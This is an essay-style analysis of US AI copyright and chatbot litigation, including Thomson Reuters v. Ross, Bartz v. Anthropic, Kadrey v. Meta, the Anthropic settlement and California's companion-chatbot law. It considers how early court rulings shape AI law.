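Describing the AI in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* as non-generative gives later judges a reason not to apply the ruling to generative AI. They have more reason to apply it if they see the case as an ordinary copyright case, because a decision based on general copyright principles does not depend on the kind of AI involved. World IP Review's *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no 'ordinary copyright case'* (2026) objected to calling the case ordinary.

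### Was the prediction right?

Two groups disagreed about whether the court was right. Authors Alliance, which supports authors who want their work widely read and reused, argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had done "a disservice to fair use" and misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect words when there are only a few ways to express an idea, which may well be true of a one-sentence summary of a legal rule. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomed the decision in a blog post titled *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Both groups treat the decision as important well beyond legal search engines.

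Some of the press also made the ruling sound broader than it was. TechSpot's headline, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), mentioned neither the search engine nor the competition with Westlaw. A company that learns about the case from headlines will think the court applied a much broader rule than it did.

Judges have been more careful so far. In June 2025, four months after Bibas's ruling, two federal judges in northern California accepted fair use defences for training language models on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Although Bibas's ruling was the only earlier one of its kind, both judges disagreed with him and refused to count lost licence fees for AI training as market harm.

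The appeals court's decision carries more weight, but it binds only the federal trial courts of Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Most generative AI suits are in California and New York. When Getty moved its case to California, it left a court that would now have to follow *Ross*.

Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected litigants in the pending AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. A likely venue is the combined litigation against OpenAI in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein received competing briefs on fair use in October 2026. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told him that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replied that a licence bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, does not prove that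 a broader market exists, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Sag was also one of the professors who had supported Ross. The briefs repeat the dispute over headnotes, but with much better evidence, because AI companies now pay publishers for content.

Neither brief gives *Ross* its own section, although the Copyright Alliance gives one each to *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. This is a small sign that lawyers see *Ross* as useful support rather than as the answer to the question before Stein.

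Courts would sometimes be right to apply *Ross* to generative AI. If a company trained a chatbot on Westlaw's headnotes and sold it to law firms as a replacement for Westlaw, the court's reasoning about competition would fit almost perfectly, even though the chatbot is generative. The same reasoning fits a novelist's claim against a general-purpose chatbot poorly. A careful judge should ask whether the defendant copied the work to make a substitute for it, and whether the AI is generative is only a rough guide to the answer.

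The prediction about companies' behaviour has been less accurate. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta kept training larger models after Bibas ruled. Some signed licences with publishers, but such deals had begun in 2023, and the companies also faced other lawsuits. Ross did shut down, but that was four years before Bibas found it liable, and it blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

### Narrow holdings

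As one remedy for bad early precedents, Solow-Niederman suggests that the first courts to face a new technology consider narrow holdings, which confine a decision to the facts of the case. She cites *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court limited its ruling on mobile phone location records and repeated an older warning not to "embarrass the future".

Bibas's remark about non-generative AI is a small example. It took him no effort to add, and it made it easy for the California judges to treat their cases as different. But his ruling never bound them, so they could have done so without the remark, and it is hard to know how much difference it made.

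The appeal shows that a narrow ruling is not always available. The Third Circuit could have avoided AI altogether by holding that copyright did not protect the headnotes. But this narrowest ground would have meant a win for Ross, and judges who thought Ross should lose could not honestly have chosen it just to keep the ruling narrow. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges seemed more interested in fair use at the hearing. Once the judges decided that the headnotes were protected, they had to rule on fair use or send it back for a jury to decide.

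A narrow ruling was also easier in *Ross* than it will be in the cases Solow-Niederman cares most about, because Ross had closed and the judges could hold it liable without disrupting a service anyone still used. A court that ruled against the developer of a working chatbot would have to decide what to do about the model, and Solow-Niederman explains that a developer cannot remove contested works from a trained model without retraining it. She thinks this may force courts to choose between preserving the status quo and making a sweeping change that punishes companies for breaking a rule nobody had yet announced.

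Solow-Niederman has another doubt about her proposal. Narrow rulings are satisfactory only if people with other grievances can sue or get help elsewhere. The writers who supported Thomson Reuters fear that AI will flood the market for their work. The Third Circuit could not properly have decided that issue in a case about a search engine, so its ruling for a large legal publisher did not help them. They have to wait for a case with the right facts, and the court may then reject their theory.

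The Authors Alliance wants Stein to do that. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, quotes its warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". The group argues that if judges accept the market dilution theory to deal with chatbots, it may later restrict human authors who build on existing books. The essay raises the same concern about path dependence, though here the group is resisting a broad rule that many authors would like.

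*Ross* may not be over. According to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*, Ross asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* that the court refused on 2 December 2026 and that Ross's lawyers plan to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The justices accept very few such requests. If they accepted this one, their decision in a dispute about headnotes would make law for every AI company in the country.

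### The example of Section 230

"Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?" uses Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 as its historical example of an early decision that lasted. Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress passed it in response to two libel rulings. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York held that an online service was not liable for content it had not reviewed. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state judge held that a service could be liable as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. Together, the rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 removed that reason by providing that a service should not be "treated as the publisher" of information supplied by someone else.

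That left open whether a service could still be liable once it knew a post was false. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Ken Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received death threats and complained to AOL repeatedly. He argued that AOL was liable for failing to act after he told it the advertisements were fake. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked this claim too, because a service facing liability after every complaint would delete whatever people complained about.

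The decision bound only the federal trial courts in five states, but other appeals courts adopted its broad reading, which still dominates. Congress did not change that reading when it amended Section 230 in 2018 to deal with sex trafficking. *Zeran* therefore supports the essay's claim that the first appeals court to interpret a new law can have influence far outside its own region. It is weaker evidence that odd facts make bad law, because the court's main worry, that services would delete too much, applied to almost any complaint about a post. The *Zeran* court also had few other decisions to consider. An appeals court in California or New York that takes up generative AI will have *Ross*, but also *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which reached a different result on facts much closer to those of the case before it.

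## Who sues, where, and how the suits end: authors against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

*Bartz* and *Kadrey* are two of a series of similar suits by authors. Solow-Niederman uses another, *Silverman v. OpenAI*, to show how a private claim can raise a public question. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued OpenAI in northern California, alleging that it had copied their books without permission to train the models behind ChatGPT. They pointed out that ChatGPT could produce "very accurate summaries" of the books. Besides copyright infringement, they claimed negligence, unjust enrichment, unfair competition and the removal of copyright notices.

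Solow-Niederman describes the suit as both a "retail" and a "wholesale" demand. The authors wanted compensation, but they were also asking what AI companies owe anyone whose work they use, and that question would remain even if they lost. The claim that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying the books for training went forward, but in February 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed most of the others, partly because the authors had not identified any ChatGPT output that closely resembled their text.

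Others raised the same issue in the summer of 2023. In July the Authors Guild published an open letter to AI companies in which thousands of writers complained of "endless meals for which there has been no bill". That month Karla Ortiz, one of the artists suing Stability AI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. In September the Guild filed its own class action against OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission announced a public discussion of AI and creative work. Solow-Niederman thinks lawsuits and publicity of this kind can set an agenda for legislators. She draws on Douglas Kysar's argument that a judge who engages with the details of a person's claim helps make their suffering a matter of public concern.

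This seems right, though so much was happening at once that it is hard to say what the lawsuits contributed. One clear difference is that OpenAI could ignore a letter but had to answer a complaint. Plaintiffs also choose which public question to raise. Solow-Niederman notes that the public has an interest in the free flow of information and in being able to build on existing work. OpenAI argues in court for only the part of that interest that helps its own case.

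### Few plaintiffs, few lawyers, one district

Because plaintiffs have this power, it matters who they are. Many of those in Solow-Niederman's sample were established authors and artists or large companies. Eleven of the fourteen suits were in the Northern District of California, where many technology companies have their headquarters. The other three were the Authors Guild's suit in New York, Getty's in Delaware and Walters's in Georgia. Several suits also shared lawyers. Joseph Saveri and Matthew Butterick, for example, represented Silverman against OpenAI and Meta, the artists against Stability AI, and the programmers against GitHub.

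Solow-Niederman gives several reasons why it might matter where a suit is heard. Jurors may bring local attitudes to a case. The journalist Kashmir Hill, for example, found on a book tour that audiences in San Francisco and New York reacted very differently to the idea of glasses that recognise faces. Judges may also draw on local experience, or get used to the habits of lawyers and companies they see often. When a few judges hear most of the cases, one badly fitting rule does more damage. She concedes that AI suits may be no less representative than private lawsuits in general, but calls that "a flimsy reason" to dismiss the problem.

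The suits against OpenAI did become more concentrated, though in New York. In January 2024 a judge there combined the Authors Guild's case with a similar one. In April 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges that can send related suits to one court, moved the California cases against OpenAI to New York. OpenAI had asked the panel to gather the suits in California. Silverman's case is now before Judge Sidney Stein, along with those of the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*.

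This kind of consolidation covers only the stages before trial, and each surviving case then returns to its original court. But judges usually rule on summary judgment before trial, so Stein may decide fair use for all of these plaintiffs. Consolidation also saves effort and money, an advantage the essay says little about. The parties had to fight over OpenAI's 20 million chat logs only once, and a plaintiff with little money can benefit from evidence that the *Times* paid its lawyers to obtain.

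### Two judges, two days apart

The suits against Meta and Anthropic stayed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where two judges disagreed almost at once. Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a suit by three authors. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

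Alsup treated these as separate uses. He held that training Claude was fair use and called it "quintessentially transformative". Scanning the printed books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had paid for. But he refused to excuse the pirated copies and ordered a trial over them. Anthropic had kept them in a permanent library, even those it had decided never to use for training. The authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone infringing copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that if it had, "this would be a different case".

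Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, including Silverman, had sued Meta over Llama, its family of language models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books, but negotiations with publishers stalled. After employees took the matter to Mark Zuckerberg, the company trained on books from LibGen, one of the pirate libraries Anthropic had used. Chhabria held that training on these authors' books was fair use on the evidence before him, but wrote that copying protected works to train such models without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances".

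The judges disagreed most sharply about market harm. The authors suing Anthropic argued that its models would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well, since copyright does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria called this analogy "inapt", because one person with a language model can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He thought these books probably wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie's sales but might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. Writers' groups later put this theory, known as market dilution, to the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*.

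The authors suing Meta had barely mentioned dilution and offered no real evidence of it, while Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on sales of their books. Chhabria listed what they would have needed to show:

- whether Llama could write books that competed with theirs;
- how many sales those books would take;
- how much of that harm would happen anyway if Meta had trained only on material it was free to use.

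Chhabria has the better argument about scale, but Alsup is right that copyright has never stopped a writer from learning from other people's novels and then competing with them. Chhabria answers that Meta's copying makes this competition possible, so the comparison with a differently trained model matters a great deal. That comparison is the hardest thing on his list to prove, because nobody has built a version of Llama without the copyrighted books, and a model trained on old books and licensed text might flood the market too.

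None of this discussion was necessary to the result, since the authors lost for lack of evidence, but it still influenced later litigation. Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025) described the ruling as a roadmap for future plaintiffs. The ruling also supports the worry about repeat lawyers, because one legal team's choice of argument determined what the court could decide.

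The judges' disagreement about piracy had larger financial consequences. Alsup treated building a pirated library as a use that needed its own justification. Chhabria thought downloading had to be judged by its ultimate purpose, which for Meta was training, so he found the download fair too. He left open only a claim that Meta had unlawfully shared the books with others while downloading them through file sharing. Anthropic therefore faced a trial over books from LibGen, while Meta largely escaped liability to these authors for downloading from the same library. Even though the suits were concentrated in one district, the outcome depended partly on which judge a company drew.

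Other judges are free to disagree with either ruling. Chhabria stressed that his ruling affected only thirteen authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. Alsup, however, soon allowed the case before him to proceed on behalf of many more people.

### What the $1.5 billion paid for

In July 2025 Alsup certified a class action, letting the three authors represent owners of other books that Anthropic had pirated. A copyright owner can claim between $750 and $30,000 per work without proving loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Potential damages for the roughly 482,000 books eventually covered therefore ranged from about $360 million to about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed in August to settle for $1.5 billion.

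That comes to about $3,000 a book, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). This is roughly four times the legal minimum. The money goes to authors and publishers who held rights in the listed books, about 91% of which had been claimed by July 2026. To qualify, a book needed an identifying number such as an ISBN and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Many of the seven million pirated files were duplicates or did not meet these conditions. The registration rule disadvantaged writers who had never registered their books, often because they had no publisher to do it for them.

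Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case from Alsup, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported that she rejected objections that the settlement was too small and wrongly left out some copyright owners. She cut the lawyers' fees, awarding a little over $101 million of the $187.5 million they requested. According to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, two law firms she left out of the award have appealed.

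Paying people has taken longer. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, claimants could expect the first payments in the week of 23 November 2026, covering about 70% of the award for each book. If a book's rightsholders disagree about how to split the money, they must wait for payment, and a court-appointed official can settle the dispute if they cannot. In October the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, which is not a party to the case, complained to the judge that this process was confusing, buggy and favoured publishers (PayAuthors, *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute*, 2026).

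The settlement paid for the pirated copies but did not change Alsup's ruling that training is fair use. Other judges are free to reject that ruling, so an Anthropic lawyer overstated its force in telling Reuters that it "remains the law today". The settlement also ended the authors' chance to ask an appeals court to overturn the ruling in this case. It released Anthropic only from claims over past conduct and did not cover claims about what Claude writes. Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are still suing Anthropic separately.

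Other AI companies may not learn from the case what authors hoped they would. A company can avoid liability like Anthropic's by buying used books and scanning them, but authors earn nothing from those sales.

### Changing the rules for models that already exist

Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to retrain its models. A ruling that the training itself was unlawful would have raised the problem Solow-Niederman foresaw, in which a court must either leave things as they are or punish a company under a new rule. Applying the new rule only to future conduct would seem fairer, but it would not remove the influence of contested books on models already trained on them.

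Federal courts also have limited power to make rules that apply only to future events. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Supreme Court held that when it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule in every case still open.

But money can solve more of this problem than Solow-Niederman suggests. Chhabria pointed out that a company losing on fair use will often have to buy a licence, and must stop only if it cannot or will not pay. He called the idea that rulings against AI companies would halt the technology "ridiculous". The range of damages in the Copyright Act also helps, because a court can award close to the minimum against a company that had no good way of knowing it was breaking the law. Anthropic would have struggled to make that argument about its library, because Alsup wrote in his order that the co-founder who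 downloaded most of the books knew that others had pirated them.

### More lawsuits, and lawsuits for more people

Solow-Niederman wants more lawsuits, and more varied ones, so that a single odd case is less likely to dominate the others. She therefore treats access to the courts as a question of AI policy. She draws on William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat, who say that a dispute begins only after someone notices an injury, blames somebody for it and asks for a remedy. Copyright owners often have enough money at stake to do all this, but a person whose old posts helped train a chatbot may not even notice the injury. She leaves open how to help such people without overloading the courts.

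A class action lets people share the cost of proving a claim that none of them could afford to bring alone. Most owners in *Bartz* had only to submit a form. The class action worked well there because Anthropic had treated the books alike, downloading them in bulk from the same places. A company that uses one algorithm to set thousands of rents or screen thousands of job applicants may be open to a class action for the same reason. Claims about chatbots are harder to combine because each user has a different conversation, and a judge may decide that the claims have too little in common to hear together.

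Legislators can write laws in ways that make class actions easier or harder. If they make the developer of an AI system liable, as well as the many businesses using it, more of the victims will have a claim in common. They can also set a fixed sum for each violation, so that victims don't have to prove exactly how much the system harmed them. This helps when the harm is clear only for a group. An individual author may be unable to show that their novel earned an AI company anything, even if the company could not have built its product without novels. But fixed sums multiplied across a large class can force a company to settle even a weak claim.

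The number of suits has grown. The essay's sample had fourteen suits of all kinds, while Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. More copyright suits alone add little variety, but he also describes a new wave of cases about mental health and self-harm.

### A mother's lawsuit and California's chatbot law

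*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first of these cases. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. That October she sued the app's maker and Google in federal court in Florida, arguing among other things that the app was a defective product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were responsible.

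Garcia was not a famous author or a large company, and she sued outside California and New York, so in those ways her case is what Solow-Niederman hoped for. But it concerned a death, a definite injury of the kind courts have always recognised, so it does little for people whose harms are harder to see. The two organisations that represented Garcia, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, are also repeat litigators, and filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025. Specialist lawyers like these may be the only way into court for families who could not pay for such a case themselves.

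California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill that January, three months after Garcia sued, and she testified in favour of it. In August, shortly before the legislature's final votes, the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his death.

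These suits probably helped the bill pass. They made private conversations public as evidence and gave reporters and legislators a detailed account of what the families said had gone wrong. But Garcia might have persuaded legislators without suing, and Padilla introduced the bill before Conway had made any ruling. Filing the suit seems to have mattered more than any judge's decision. The law also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so the legislature responded to a lawsuit by creating grounds for new ones, much as Solow-Niederman recommends.

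### Are the courts too slow?

Legislators in California acted within a year of Garcia's suit, while Silverman's case against OpenAI was still before Judge Stein more than three years after she filed it. Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown, argues in Lawfare that courts are too slow to guide the AI industry. By May 2026 the docket in the *New York Times* case listed more than 1,300 filings and orders, and the case still seemed far from resolved.

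Wilf-Townsend thinks delay affects who wins. While the suits were pending, companies built an industry on models trained without permission. He compares what four of them planned to invest in 2026 with Sweden's entire economic output, and doubts that many judges will use their discretion over fair use to endanger so much investment. He notes that even Alsup, whose ruling led to the only major payment so far, found a narrower basis for liability than training. Wilf-Townsend makes this argument even though he hopes courts will find that training is fair use. In other fields, delay may hold AI back, as when hospitals avoid a useful tool because nobody knows who would be liable for its mistakes.

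His argument about money is persuasive but not conclusive. Chhabria knew how much was at stake and still wrote that most companies would probably have to pay. But delay makes a penalty easier to bear. By Wilf-Townsend's figures, Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year by the spring of 2026, so the record settlement amounted to about one month's revenue. Courts can also move faster than the *Times* case suggests. Alsup let Anthropic raise fair use before he decided whether to certify a class, and he ruled on it ten months after the authors sued.

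Solow-Niederman would probably answer that courts regulate AI whether or not anyone relies on them to. She writes that it "blinks reality" to pretend otherwise. Even a slow lawsuit has effects before it ends, because companies can carry on but don't know what they will owe. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the courts "aren't going away", and like her he wants legislation to work alongside them. He suggests clear liability rules, safe harbours for companies that follow set practices, independent auditors and faster court procedures.

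They are further apart on how many courts should consider a question before anyone settles it. Solow-Niederman wants disputes to spread across the country so that judges can learn from one another's mistakes, but each additional round takes time, and companies train and sell new models in the meantime. For some questions the delay may be worth it. Judges still know little about how AI-written books affect sales of other books, and a second or third case with better evidence could improve the law considerably. It is much harder to justify waiting for several courts to decide what a chatbot should do when a child talks about suicide.
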